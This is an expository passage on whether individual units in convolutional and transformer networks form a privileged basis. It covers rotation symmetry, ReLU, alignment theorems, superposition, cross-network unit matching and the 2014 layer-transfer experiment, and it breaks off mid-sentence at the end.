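Ablations and concept scores measure how special units are in particular trained networks, but they don't explain why any unit would be special. A one-line proof shows that no unit is special in a network without nonlinearities.

### The rotation argument

Take two layers with weight matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ and no nonlinearity between them. As Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, point out, any rotation matrix O satisfies

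$$W_2 W_1 x = (W_2 O^{-1})(O W_1)\, x.$$

A network with weights $OW_1$ and $W_2O^{-1}$ therefore gives the same output as the original for every input, although each of its first-layer units is a mixture of the old ones. If the original had a unit for dogs, the new network may have none. Both networks have the same loss, so minimising it doesn't favour either one. Adding the usual penalty on the sum of squared weights doesn't change this, since rotation leaves that sum the same.

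If CNN layers worked like this, Szegedy and colleagues would have been right that units are no better than random directions. Word embeddings, which they used as a comparison, do work this way. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argue in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a layer has a privileged basis only if something in the architecture treats its axes differently from other directions.

### What a ReLU changes

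In a CNN, the activation function distinguishes single units from other directions because it acts on each unit separately. Suppose a layer of two units computes z = (1, -1) before its ReLU. The ReLU turns this into (1, 0). If we first rotate z by 45 degrees, we get (√2, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, -1), with the negative value intact.

Rotating the inputs to a ReLU can destroy information that no change to the next layer can recover. Without rotation, the ReLU maps (-1, 1) to (0, 1) and (-1, -1) to (0, 0). A 45° counterclockwise rotation turns these inputs into (-√2, 0) and (0, -√2). The ReLU then maps both to (0, 0), so later layers can't tell them apart.

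Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out exactly how much freedom remains. They looked for every invertible matrix A that has a counterpart B with

$$\sigma(Az) = B\,\sigma(z) \quad \text{for all } z,$$

where σ is the activation function. If σ does nothing, any A qualifies, which is the rotation argument again. For a ReLU, only matrices that reorder the units and multiply each by a positive number qualify. Doubling a unit's value, for example, is harmless if the next layer halves the weight it gives that unit.

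This applies to changes made before the ReLU. The next layer can always undo a rotation made after the ReLU, because the next operation is linear. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) confirms this in a small ReLU network, where adjusting the next layer's weights cancelled the rotation to machine precision. The next layer could also have undone the rotation in Network Dissection, so the loss of detectors reflected how training had arranged the features.

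Rotations before the ReLU reduce accuracy substantially, even when the later layers are retrained. Godfrey and colleagues applied one to a layer of a five-layer CNN trained on CIFAR-10, froze the network up to that point and trained the remaining layers for another 50 epochs. Accuracy fell much further than it did after a random reordering and rescaling of the units. Brown and colleagues rotated and froze one layer after another, retraining the rest each time. The error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had random, untrained weights.

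These results show that a layer's weights suit its particular axes, but not that the axes have recognisable meanings. To look for a link between the two, Godfrey and colleagues repeated the rotation test from Network Dissection on the block outputs of three ImageNet networks. In an ordinary ResNet-50, which applies a ReLU there, the share of units matching a concept fell as the outputs were rotated. The share stayed about the same in a ResNet-50 trained without that ReLU, and rose in a ConvNeXt, which also has no activation function there. The two networks without the ReLU had far fewer matching units before rotation, so their shares had less room to fall, but this doesn't explain the rise in the ConvNeXt.

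*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) uses artificial activation functions whose axes an experimenter can rotate to any angle. According to *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025), activations tended to align with the function's axes and to follow them when they were rotated. However, the experiment did not establish that the function alone was enough to cause this.

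### When linear agreement forces units to match

A ReLU rules out free rotation within one network. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove in *Contravariance Theory* that, under certain conditions, two networks that solve the same task must use the same set of axes.

Let $z^A(x)$ and $z^B(x)$ be the values in one layer of networks A and B before the activation function. The networks are weakly aligned at that layer if

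$$z^B(x) = T z^A(x) + a$$

for every input x in the task, where T is a matrix that never sends two different points to the same place. They are strongly aligned if each unit j of A has its own partner i in B with $z^B_i = \alpha_j z^A_j$ for some non-zero number $\alpha_j$. If B's values are A's values turned by 45 degrees, the two are weakly aligned but not strongly aligned.

The theorem concerns "used" axes. A ReLU unit is used if its pre-activation is positive on some inputs and negative on others, and if the next layer gives it a non-zero weight. If the pre-activation is positive on every input, the ReLU has no effect and the unit is linear. Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty by $m_\ell(\varepsilon)$, the smallest number of used units in layer ℓ that a network of the given architecture needs to reduce its loss to ε.

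If A and B are weakly aligned at layer ℓ and also at layer ℓ + 1, and no two used units switch on at the same boundary, then every used unit of A has a partner in B. A network that solves the task has at least $m_\ell(\varepsilon)$ such units, so

$$\text{AxisAlign}_\ell(A, B) \ge \frac{m_\ell(\varepsilon)}{d_\ell},$$

where AxisAlign is the fraction of A's units with a partner and $d_\ell$ is the width of A's layer. If the layer has 256 units and the task requires 200, at least 78% of them have partners.

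The proof uses the corner in the graph of a ReLU. As a unit's value passes through zero, the slope of its output jumps from 0 to 1, which puts a kink in the next layer's values. Suppose A has two units, and B's axes are A's turned by 45 degrees. A's next-layer values then have kinks along the lines $z_1 = 0$ and $z_2 = 0$, whereas B's have them along $z_1 = z_2$ and $z_1 = -z_2$. At the point (0, 1), only A's values have a kink. Weak alignment at the next layer means that B's values in that layer are T′ times A's, plus a constant, for some matrix T′. Multiplying by T′ also multiplies the jump in slope, and because T′ maps different points to different points, it can't turn a non-zero jump into zero. B's values would therefore need a kink at (0, 1) too, which contradicts the assumption about its axes.

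The kinks of the two networks must therefore lie in the same places. Each used unit of A is zero on a flat boundary, and some unit of B must be zero on the same boundary. Two linear functions that are zero on the same boundary are multiples of each other, so the two units are partners by definition.

The multiple can be negative, so a unit for edges that go from dark to bright could match one for edges that go from bright to dark. For the same reason, an exact pair of opposite Gabor filters would count as one used axis. The theorem also does not restrict what the units respond to. A and B could share a unit that responds to both dogs and car wheels, and that unit would count as perfectly aligned.

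### From the last layer backwards

The theorem assumes agreement at two neighbouring layers, which itself needs an explanation. Yamins and Nayebi's second main theorem starts from agreement at a single late layer and works backwards. If A and B agree at layer r + 1 after a linear map, we can write the same values as two sums,

$$b + \sum_j v_j\, \varphi(g_j(x)) = \tilde b + \sum_i \tilde v_i\, \varphi(\tilde g_i(x)),$$

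where φ is the activation function, $g_j(x)$ is the value of A's unit j in layer r before φ, and the symbols with tildes belong to B. Suppose both layers are minimal, meaning roughly that none of their units merge with or cancel one another. Then, with rare exceptions, the terms on the two sides must match one for one. The units of layer r are therefore partners, which makes the networks agree at that layer, and the same step applies to the layer before it. Yamins and Nayebi call this zippering.

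The exceptions include networks with blocks of layers that together leave their input unchanged, which A and B could contain at different depths. Yamins and Nayebi prove that, for minimal networks, such cases occupy zero volume in the space of possible weights. But training doesn't pick weights at random. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason why it should favour the exceptions, but they leave the question open.

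### Over-sized and imperfectly matched networks

Real networks agree only approximately, so Yamins and Nayebi also prove versions that allow for error. Let e be the mismatch at the last compared layer, and let G limit how much it can grow on the way back to an earlier layer with d units. The fraction of units in that earlier layer that match with accuracy θ is then at least

$$1 - \frac{1}{d}\left(\frac{G\,e}{1-\theta}\right)^2.$$

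G is a product with one factor for each step backwards. If every factor were 2, going back five layers would multiply the squared error by 4⁵, or 1,024. This could push the bound below zero, where it guarantees nothing. The theorem shows that the mismatch must vanish as the error does, but it doesn't show how small the error has to be in AlexNet or ResNet, because Yamins and Nayebi haven't calculated these factors for any standard architecture.

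Minimality is harder to defend, because one can add a unit with zero outgoing weight to any network, or duplicate a unit and split its outgoing weights between the copies, without changing the network's function. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) studies a broad class of such function-preserving changes in networks with one hidden layer. All of them amount to adding, duplicating or rescaling features. A network with more surplus units has more of these equivalent versions, and two networks with exactly the same function can represent inputs with almost unrelated patterns of similarity.

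Single units still have some special status, because Theiss and colleagues also prove that every feature the function needs appears in at least one unit, up to duplication and scaling. A layer can contain surplus units of this kind, but they don't rotate the essential features away from single units. A unit picked at random from a very wide layer may be one of the surplus ones.

Trained CNNs have surplus units. In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) trained the same architectures at different widths and looked for units they could remove without changing the network's answers, and for units whose activity was a weighted sum of other units' activity. In ResNet-18 and Inception-v3, the number of units that could be removed harmlessly grew faster than the network itself. If a task needs 200 units, the theorem guarantees partners for 78% of the units in a layer of 256, but only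 20% in a layer of 1,024.

Yamins and Nayebi reply that m should be compared with the width of a layer, not with the total number of weights. They consider a ResNet's layers fairly narrow for a task as broad as ImageNet, so they expect m to be a moderate or large share of the width. They suggest testing this guess by narrowing single layers or pruning units until performance drops. A low m would weaken only the guarantee, because if two networks were weakly aligned at neighbouring layers, all their used units would still have partners, including those the task doesn't strictly require.

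### More features than units

Even in a privileged basis, some units are polysemantic. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, show a unit in a late layer of InceptionV1 that responds to both dogs' noses and metal poles. One possible explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units, so some features must share units.

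The table below shows how three features can share two units, whose outputs are h₁ and h₂. The last three columns show what three units in the next layer recover by computing ReLU(h₁ - h₂), ReLU(h₂ - h₁) and ReLU(h₁ + h₂ - 1).

| Present in the image | h₁ | h₂ | Fur | Wheel | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fur | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wheel | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
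| Text | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fur and wheel | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Two units can represent three features if the first responds to fur and text and the second responds to wheels and text. The code fails only when fur and a wheel appear together, because the next layer then wrongly detects text. If fur and wheels each appear independently in 1% of images, this happens in one of every 10,000 images, a small error rate in exchange for representing a third feature.

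The axes are special even though neither unit has a single meaning. If we rotate the layer by 45 degrees before its ReLU, a wheel gives (0, 0.71) and text gives (0, 1.41), the same output as a wheel at twice the strength. A basis is privileged if its axes matter to the computation, even if each axis carries several features.

Elhage and colleagues explain why networks would accept this trade. They gave each feature i an importance $I_i$ and a direction $W_i$, and trained small networks to compress a list of features and then recover it. If one feature is active at strength 1, the error is

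$$\sum_i I_i \big(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(\lVert W_i \rVert^2 + b_i)\big)^2 + \sum_{i \ne j} I_j \, \mathrm{ReLU}(W_j \cdot W_i + b_j)^2,$$

where the b's are learned constants. The first sum is the cost of failing to recover the active feature, and the second is the cost of false readings for the others. Without the ReLU, any overlap between directions is costly, and storing more features than dimensions never pays. The ReLU makes negative overlaps free. Three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane overlap by -0.5, so each feature can be active alone without disturbing the other two. Five directions are 72 degrees apart, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) calculates that when two neighbours are active together, each reads 1.31 instead of 1.

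Those directions could point anywhere in the plane, because this model has no ReLU in its compressed layer. When Elhage and colleagues added one, the features lined up with units or small sets of units. With ten features and five units, every unit had one meaning as long as features were present at least half the time. When features were present between 20% and 50% of the time, the three most important had units of their own and the next three shared the remaining two in a binary code, so units with one meaning and polysemantic units can coexist in the same layer. When features were present less than about 4% of the time, each of the ten had its own pair of units, which used all ten possible pairs.

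The model is artificial. Its hidden ReLU only hinders copying the features, and Elhage and colleagues found that the network bypasses it whenever possible. They also showed the best of 1,000 training runs for each setting, and they are unsure how much of what they found applies to real networks. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) describes a proof by Lecomte and colleagues that random starting weights can produce polysemantic units even when there are more units than features, so such units do not always imply a shortage of space.

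Superposition could also undermine the linear agreement that Yamins and Nayebi assume. Suppose a second network has the same features and number of units, but represents fur as (1, 1), a wheel as (0, 1) and text as (1, 0). In the first network, text is the sum of fur and wheel, so a linear map between the two networks would send text to (1, 2) instead of (1, 0). Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) analysed the general case in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*. If two networks compress the same features in independent random ways, two standard measures of similarity drop to roughly the number of units divided by the number of features, or about 0.1 for 100 units and 1,000 features. Networks trained on the same images probably compress features in more similar ways, and *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) reports that the axes of separately trained CNNs agree more than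 chance would predict.

### Why directions may not be enough

Under superposition, features don't each have their own unit, but each still has its own direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes a strong form of this view, that directions are the best way to represent every concept, from a weaker form, that they are an effective way to do so. The evidence it cites, such as success in steering models along single directions, supports the weaker form.

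Black and colleagues object that a direction does not specify scale. Suppose a feature has strength a, and two units in the next layer compute ReLU(a) and ReLU(a - 2). Their outputs are (1, 0) at a = 1 and (3, 1) at a = 3, so changing only the feature's strength changes the direction of the next layer's output. When Black and colleagues scaled up the response of a hidden layer in InceptionV1 to a photograph of a cougar, the network classified the photograph as a cheetah.

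One proposal is to describe a layer by regions of its activation space. Each later ReLU divides this space in two, and together they cut it into pieces called polytopes. Within a polytope, the same units are on, so the rest of the network is a single linear map plus a constant. A direction therefore has a consistent effect within a polytope, but its effect may be different in a distant one.

The experiments only partly support this. Groups of nearby activations mostly had one meaning, but so did many directions found by a standard factorisation method. In trained InceptionV1, boundaries were slightly denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class, and the difference was larger in layers closer to the output. When Black and colleagues scaled activations up, the predicted class often changed where boundaries were sparse, although they had expected it to change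 where boundaries were dense. The number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of units, and Black and colleagues doubt whether the gain in accuracy justifies giving up directions that are valid everywhere.

Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, also replace single units with directions, but they look for these directions among vectors called centroids rather than among activations. They compute an input's centroid by adding up the rows of the matrix that describes how slight changes in a layer's input alter the output of the part of the network under study. The centroid summarises what the network does next to inputs in that region. They argue that a direction in activations is necessary for a feature but not sufficient, because a later layer can multiply it by zero. Saha and colleagues' direction, which tracked motion closely but could be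 removed with little effect on accuracy, is an example. In a ResNet-50, the centroids for two kinds of texture separated along different directions.

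## Matching filters across separately trained networks

If the units of a layer are arbitrary axes, as Szegedy and colleagues proposed, two networks that start from different random weights should end up with different axes, even if they have the same architecture and see the same images. If the images and the task favour particular units, much the same units should appear in both networks. Researchers can test this without concept labels or raters, because they don't need to decide what any unit means. Yamins and Nayebi's theorems give reason to expect shared units, but real networks meet the theorems' assumptions only roughly.

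### Pairing the units

Unit 12 in one network has no reason to correspond to unit 12 in another, because a network works just as well with its units in a different order. Researchers therefore pair units by behaviour. They run both networks on the same images, record every unit's activation at every position, and compute the correlation between each unit i of the first network and each unit j of the second:

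$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{E[(x_i - \mu_i)(y_j - \mu_j)]}{\sigma_i \, \sigma_j},$$

where x and y are the activations, μ their averages and σ their standard deviations. The result is 1 if the two activations rise and fall in exact proportion, even if one unit's values are ten times as large as the other's.

These invented correlations for two layers of three units show why the next step matters:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
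|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Semi-matching pairs each unit of A with its best partner in B, even if another unit has the same partner. It pairs both A1 and A2 with B1, and A3 with B2, for an average correlation of 0.77. One-to-one matching uses every unit once and maximises the total correlation. It pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2, and A3 with B3, and the average falls to 0.57. A third method keeps only mutual nearest neighbours, pairs in which each unit is the other's best partner. It pairs A1 with B1 and A3 with B2, and leaves A2 and B3 unpaired.

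One-to-one matching needs layers of equal width. Semi-matching doesn't, but it flatters wide layers. Suppose layers X and Y have three units each and nothing in common, while layer Z has six units, copies of all of X's and all of Y's. Semi-matching scores X against Z as 1 and Y against Z as 1, which wrongly suggests that X and Y are alike. To avoid this, Khosla and Williams introduced soft matching in *Soft Matching Distance*. It computes

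$$s = \max_P \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,\rho_{ij},$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the share of the total weight that links unit i to unit j. Every unit of the first layer must give out the same total share, and every unit of the second must receive the same total share. It is like planning deliveries from one set of warehouses to another. Each unit of X can send only half its share to its copy in Z and has to send the rest to units unrelated to it, so the score is 0.5. For layers of equal width, soft matching gives the same result as one-to-one matching.

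### What two AlexNets had in common

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four AlexNets from different random initial weights, without the original's split across two processors. All four reached between 58.6% and 58.9% accuracy on ImageNet. Li and colleagues then compared how the units in two of the networks responded to the validation photographs.

In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations close to 1 and the worst about 0.3. Semi-matching and one-to-one matching mostly chose the same partner for units that had a close match. For other units, one-to-one matching often chose a much less correlated partner. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks may use different numbers of units for the same job. If one network covers human faces with six filters and the other with five, one-to-one matching has to pair one of the six with an almost unrelated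 filter. Mutual information, which also captures nonlinear relationships, gave similar results, with seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer unchanged.

To find features that the networks shared only as groups, Li and colleagues predicted each unit of one network from a weighted sum of the other network's units. They fitted the weights W by minimising

$$\lVert Y - WX \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i,j} |W_{ij}|,$$

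where X and Y are the two layers' activations. The second term is a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. If the prediction stays accurate under a substantial penalty, a few units are enough to reproduce each unit of the other network. The table gives the prediction errors for three penalties alongside the results for single units:

| Layer | Units without a partner above 0.5 | Error, λ = 0 | Error, λ = 0.001 | Error, λ = 0.1 |
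|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 0.170 | 0.172 | 0.517 |
| 2 | 37% | 0.372 | 0.392 | 0.514 |
| 3 | 63% | 0.434 | 0.462 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 92% | 0.478 | 0.477 | 0.488 |
| 5 | 75% | 0.484 | 0.436 | 0.477 |

In the first two layers, the middle penalty hardly raised the error. In the first layer, with a slightly stronger penalty, an average of 4.7 units predicted each unit of the other network. In the second layer, with the middle penalty, 2.5 were enough. A clustering algorithm also found small groups of units, such as four in each network that covered the same four-dimensional space with different axes. Li and colleagues conclude that these layers represent some features with a single unit that both networks learn, and others with a small group of units that each network divides up differently.

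The results for the later layers, which Szegedy and colleagues had made their claim about, are harder to interpret. In the fifth layer, the mapping had a higher error with no penalty than with the heaviest penalty, although a mapping that is free to use any weights should fit at least as well. This suggests a problem in fitting the mapping. Li and colleagues say they don't fully understand the poor results above the second layer, so they left open whether the unmatched units there belong to shared groups or are unique to one network.

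The 0.5 threshold is also hard to interpret without a baseline, because two layers that distinguish the same images will have somewhat correlated units even if their axes are arbitrary.

### Rotating one network of the pair

Randomly rotating one network's activations provides a baseline for how well filters match across networks. The rotation changes the axes but preserves the distances between images in the layer. It should make the axes match less well if the two networks share units, but have no effect if they share only the arrangement of images.

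Khosla and Williams rotated one network's activations in steps, using the same fractional rotations as Network Dissection, and computed the soft matching score at each step. For two ResNet-20s trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts, the score was highest with the original units and fell steadily as the rotation increased, in both an early and a late convolutional layer. The same happened between a ResNet-20 and a VGG-16, and between networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Many popular measures of similarity between networks would miss this effect because they give the same value before and after a rotation.

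In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2025; first released in 2024 and published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026), Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues asked whether the tuning of single units matters in brains as well as in artificial networks. They found that units in vision and hearing networks, and responses in sensory brain areas, agree better across systems than rotated versions do, according to de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026).

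De Varda and colleagues used the same matching method on language models. It chooses each unit's partner on one set of inputs and measures their correlation on another, since the best match among many candidates is partly luck. They also searched for the rotation that makes two systems agree best, which gives an upper limit on agreement. The native axes of convolutional networks come much closer to this limit than those of language models. When de Varda and colleagues compared one language model with the 12 others in their set, the average correlation was 0.27 with the native axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference was small but positive in all 12 comparisons. These figures come from the running sum to which each block of the model adds its output, where no activation function acts on single units.

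### Two standards for convergence

Brown and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about CNNs. They trained pairs of ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10 at widths up to 32 times the standard one, matched the units one to one and averaged the correlations over all layers. The average hardly changed as width increased, though it should have approached 1 if very wide networks learned the same units. At every width except the narrowest, the average was also lower for two trained networks than for two networks with random weights.

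This is compatible with the rotation results. Both studies used ResNet-20s trained on CIFAR-10, but they made different comparisons. Khosla and Williams compared a trained pair with the same pair after rotation, and took any loss of agreement as evidence of shared axes. Brown and colleagues compared a trained pair with an untrained pair and with perfect agreement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trained pair scores 0.4 before rotation and 0.3 after it, while an untrained pair scores 0.5 both times. The trained networks then agree less overall, but only their agreement depends on the axes. Untrained networks may score well because their units compute similar, simple functions of the image, so almost any unit has a close match in the other network.

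Testing whether training produces shared axes therefore requires measuring the loss from rotation before and after training, which De Varda and colleagues did for language models of five sizes. The average loss was 0.003 before training, too small to distinguish from zero, and 0.014 after. For CNNs, the two studies together support the modest claim that separately trained networks have related but far from identical axes.

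Brown and colleagues also challenged the evidence for convergence from weight averaging. Earlier studies had reordered one network's units to match another's and then averaged the two sets of weights. In wide networks trained on CIFAR-10, the averaged network worked almost as well as the originals, which suggested that the two had learned nearly the same units. But Brown and colleagues found that even without reordering, averaging worked better in wider networks than in narrower ones. Averaging a trained network with a random one also did less damage in wider networks. Wide networks evidently tolerate a lot of noise, so the success of averaging makes their units seem more similar than they are.

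Agreement increased sharply when the networks shared their early layers. Brown and colleagues trained one ConvNeXt on CIFAR-10, copied its first blocks into a second network, froze them and trained the rest from new random weights. Sharing two blocks was enough to raise the matched correlation of the later layers significantly. The same procedure also worked for vision transformers on ImageNet. Both designs have skip connections, which may preserve the axes of the early blocks in later layers. Some of the variation between separately trained networks may therefore start in the first few layers, where each network learns its own axes.

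### Units shared by classifiers and image generators

Networks trained for different purposes can also share units. *Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2023) looked for shared units in five image-recognition networks and three GANs. The recognition networks were two vision transformers and three ResNet-50s, one trained with class labels, one with captions and one without labels.

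A GAN can't process a photograph the way a classifier does, so Dravid and colleagues recorded its feature maps while it generated 1,600 images, then ran the recognition network on those images. They enlarged the smaller feature maps to match the larger ones and correlated units across all images and positions, comparing every layer of one network with every layer of the other. They kept pairs in which each unit was among the other's five nearest neighbours. To find units common to all the recognition networks, they looked for GAN units with a partner in each. They then merged GAN units that matched each other, since several can respond to the same thing.

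This typically left about 50 concepts for a given dataset and set of models. For pictures of people holding a tench, a kind of fish, the concepts included heads, hands, shirts and the fish, but also contours, shading and skin tone.

Finding some mutual nearest neighbours does not show that two networks have matching filters, because the most highly correlated pair of units always qualifies, however low its correlation. Dravid and colleagues obtained better evidence by using the pairs to guide a GAN. They searched for the GAN input that best reproduced a given photograph, and rewarded the search for activating the GAN's units in the same places as their partners in the recognition networks. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, this raised pixel accuracy from 13.99 to 15.42 decibels. With a GAN that generates only cats, matching the units to a photograph of a dog produced a cat in the dog's pose.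 The paired units therefore carry information about shape and position that transfers between the networks. Still, fifty concepts are very few for networks with thousands of units.

### Shared units in larger networks

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) counted shared units in much larger networks. The units came from fully connected layers in transformers, so the results apply to convolutional filters only by analogy. The vision models had between 80 million and 5 billion weights, and the language models had between about 100 million and 30 billion. For vision, they generated 50,000 images with one model, ran a recognition model of similar size on them, and counted the pairs of units, one from each model, that were each other's nearest neighbour.

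The number of shared units R followed a power law,

$$R = c\,N^{\alpha},$$

where N is the average number of units in the two models and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7 for both vision and language. At α = 0.6, a model with ten times as many units has about four times as many shared ones, so the shared fraction falls by 60%.

A larger pool of units might produce more mutual nearest neighbours by chance, so Dravid and colleagues ran two checks. Untrained networks had few such pairs, and the number of pairs showed no consistent trend with network size. In trained networks, the trend with size disappeared when the researchers scrambled the inputs so that the compared activations no longer came from the same image or text. The low count in untrained networks is compatible with Brown and colleagues' high correlations. If many units behave alike, they can all correlate strongly with one another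 while few pairs are each other's best match.

To explain the power law, Dravid and colleagues assume that features compete for a limited number of units. The feature of rank r has importance $w_r \propto r^{-\beta}$, with β above 1, and $s_r$ measures how cleanly a single unit represents it. The network maximises

$$\sum_r w_r \log(1 + s_r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N,$$

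where κ is a constant. The logarithm means that separating a badly mixed feature helps more than purifying one that is already clean. The best allocation is

$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1$$

for features up to rank $r_0$, and 0 for the rest, which stay mixed with others. The cut-off $r_0$ grows as $N^{1/\beta}$.

Suppose β = 2 and $r_0$ = 100. The 10th feature then scores 99, the 50th scores 3 and the 80th scores about 0.6. If units can be matched across two networks only at scores of 3 or more, the networks share 50 units. With about four times as many units in each network, $r_0$ rises to 200, the number of shared units rises to 100, and the 10th feature's score rises to 399. Less important features remain mixed, and the mixtures can differ between networks, so these features rarely match.

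The exponent is a weak test of this model because α = 1/β and β can be chosen to fit. The model also makes a more informative prediction, that shared units should become purer as networks grow while the rest stay mixed. Dravid and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the top 20 images for units of several OpenCLIP vision networks and asked whether each set reflected a single visual feature. The proportion of units that passed rose with network size among the shared units and fell among the others. This is rough evidence of purity because the test used only top images.

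In a language model, Dravid and colleagues took a shared unit that responded to JavaScript and ranked a whole dataset of programs in several languages by how strongly each activated it. The top-ranked programs were almost exactly the JavaScript ones, with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 would mean the unit found all of them and nothing else. An unshared unit that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09.

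### The same features in different mixtures

Networks can also have the same features without having matching units. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, calculated how much superposition lowers the matching score. If one network has a separate unit for each feature, while a unit in the other mixes n uncorrelated features equally, the best correlation between them is

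$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

For three features this is 0.58, and for four it is 0.5. The networks may also group features differently. If one network pairs feature 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, and the other pairs 2 with 3 and 4 with 5, and so on, then each unit shares one of its two features with its best match. The correlation is again 0.5. Many of the AlexNet units that failed the 0.5 threshold could therefore have represented features that the other network also had.

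Longon and colleagues trained small artificial networks to compress 64 known features into 8, 16 or 32 units. Networks that differed only in their random starting weights mixed the same features differently. The researchers then trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each network. Matching the resulting directions instead of the units raised the soft matching score sharply for networks with 16 and 32 units but lowered it for those with 8, perhaps because the two 8-unit networks had few features in common.

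Longon and colleagues repeated the comparison with two ResNet-50s and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet from different random starts. Agreement rose in a deep layer of the ResNets and in both transformer layers they tested, but it fell in a middle layer of the ResNets. They suggest that the middle layer has less superposition to undo, so the autoencoder's errors outweigh the benefit. This is plausible, but they have no independent measure of superposition in these networks. They also acknowledge that an autoencoder may create new representations instead of recovering existing features.

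If their interpretation is right, low matching scores underestimate how much two networks have learned in common. Some of the shared features would also lie along directions that no single unit represents. That would fit Szegedy and colleagues' view of high layers better than the rotation results do.

### Shared units without a clear meaning

De Varda and colleagues point out that whether an axis recurs across networks is a separate question from whether it has a recognisable meaning. Longon and colleagues suggest that networks may tend to converge on similar mixtures of features, in which case even a widely shared unit could be polysemantic. Khosla and Williams write that most hidden units seem to have no clear meaning, and they present their measure as a way to compare such units without labels.

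Correlation can also pair units that respond to different things. If cows nearly always stand on grass in the test images, a cow unit in one network will correlate with a grass unit in the other. Rotating a layer doesn't reveal this mismatch, but testing the networks on images of cows on beaches would.

Matching doesn't show how much a network depends on a unit. Dravid and colleagues report that removing all the shared units severely damages a model's performance, but this doesn't show how much any one of them matters. A unit without a partner may matter just as much, for instance if the other network divides its function among several units.

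## The 2014 experiment that transplanted layers between networks

Even if two networks have closely matching units, the filters from one may not work in the other, because the layers above must also be able to use their output. Yosinski and colleagues tested this directly in 2014 by copying the lower layers of one trained network into another, training the remaining layers on a different task, and measuring how much the transplant reduced accuracy.

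The first layers of networks look much the same whatever task the networks learn, but the last layer is specific to its task because it has one output for each class in the training set. Somewhere in between, the features have to change from general to specific. The 2014 experiment was designed to find where this happens and whether the change is sudden or spread over several layers.

### Generality as transfer performance

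Yosinski and colleagues defined the generality of features learned on task A as the extent to which those features can be used for another task B. Generality therefore depends on the pair of tasks as well as on the layer, so the same layer could be general for transfer from dogs to cats but specific for transfer from dogs to aeroplanes. The definition also leaves out what units mean. A polysemantic unit can be general if layers trained on B can use it, and a unit that detects parking meters without error is little help in telling birds apart.

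The main experiment divided ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random into two sets of 500, A and B, with about 645,000 images each. A random division makes the two tasks similar. ImageNet has 13 classes of cat, from tabbies to snow leopards, so each half gets six or seven on average, and a network trained on A should develop features that also help with the cats in B.

The network was a standard version of AlexNet, in which layer 8 produces the class scores. One copy, baseA, learned task A, and another, baseB, learned task B. Training took 450,000 steps of 256 images each, or roughly 180 passes through half of ImageNet.

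### Four ways to rebuild a network

The next step was to cut the trained networks after layer n, keep the lower part and replace everything above it with new random weights. For n = 3, this gives four networks, all of which then train on B:

| Network | Source of layers 1–3 | Layers 1–3 during training | Layers 4–8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B3B | baseB | Frozen | Start at random and learn |
| A3B | baseA | Frozen | Start at random and learn |
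| B3B⁺ | baseB | Fine-tuned | Start at random and learn |
| A3B⁺ | baseA | Fine-tuned | Start at random and learn |

Yosinski and colleagues did this for every n from 1 to 7, and also in reverse, copying B's layers into networks that they then trained on A. They left out n = 8 because B8B would just be baseB, and A8B would never have been trained on B.

If A3B is as accurate as baseB, the features of layer 3 are general, at least for B. If A3B is less accurate, the features may be specific to A, or the transplant itself may have lowered the accuracy. All eight layers of baseB adjusted to one another during training, whereas layers 4 to 8 of A3B start from random weights and have to adapt to layers that can no longer change.

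B3B, which Yosinski and colleagues call a selffer network, undergoes the same operation without a change of task. Its first three layers come from baseB, so good weights for the layers above must exist, because baseB had them. If B3B is still less accurate than baseB, the copied features can't be the cause, and training must have failed to find weights as good as baseB's. Yosinski and colleagues attribute such failures to fragile co-adaptation, in which units in neighbouring layers come to depend on one another in a way that the upper layers can't relearn alone.

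The 2014 experiment didn't identify the dependencies between layers, but one might arise from superposition, where a layer represents more features than it has units. For example, if two units together represent fur, wheels and text, the next layer needs particular weights to separate them. When both layers train together, their weights can adjust to each other step by step. If the lower layer is frozen and the upper one restarts from random weights, only the upper layer can adjust, and training may reach a worse solution.

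With a(·) for accuracy, the control divides the total loss into two parts:

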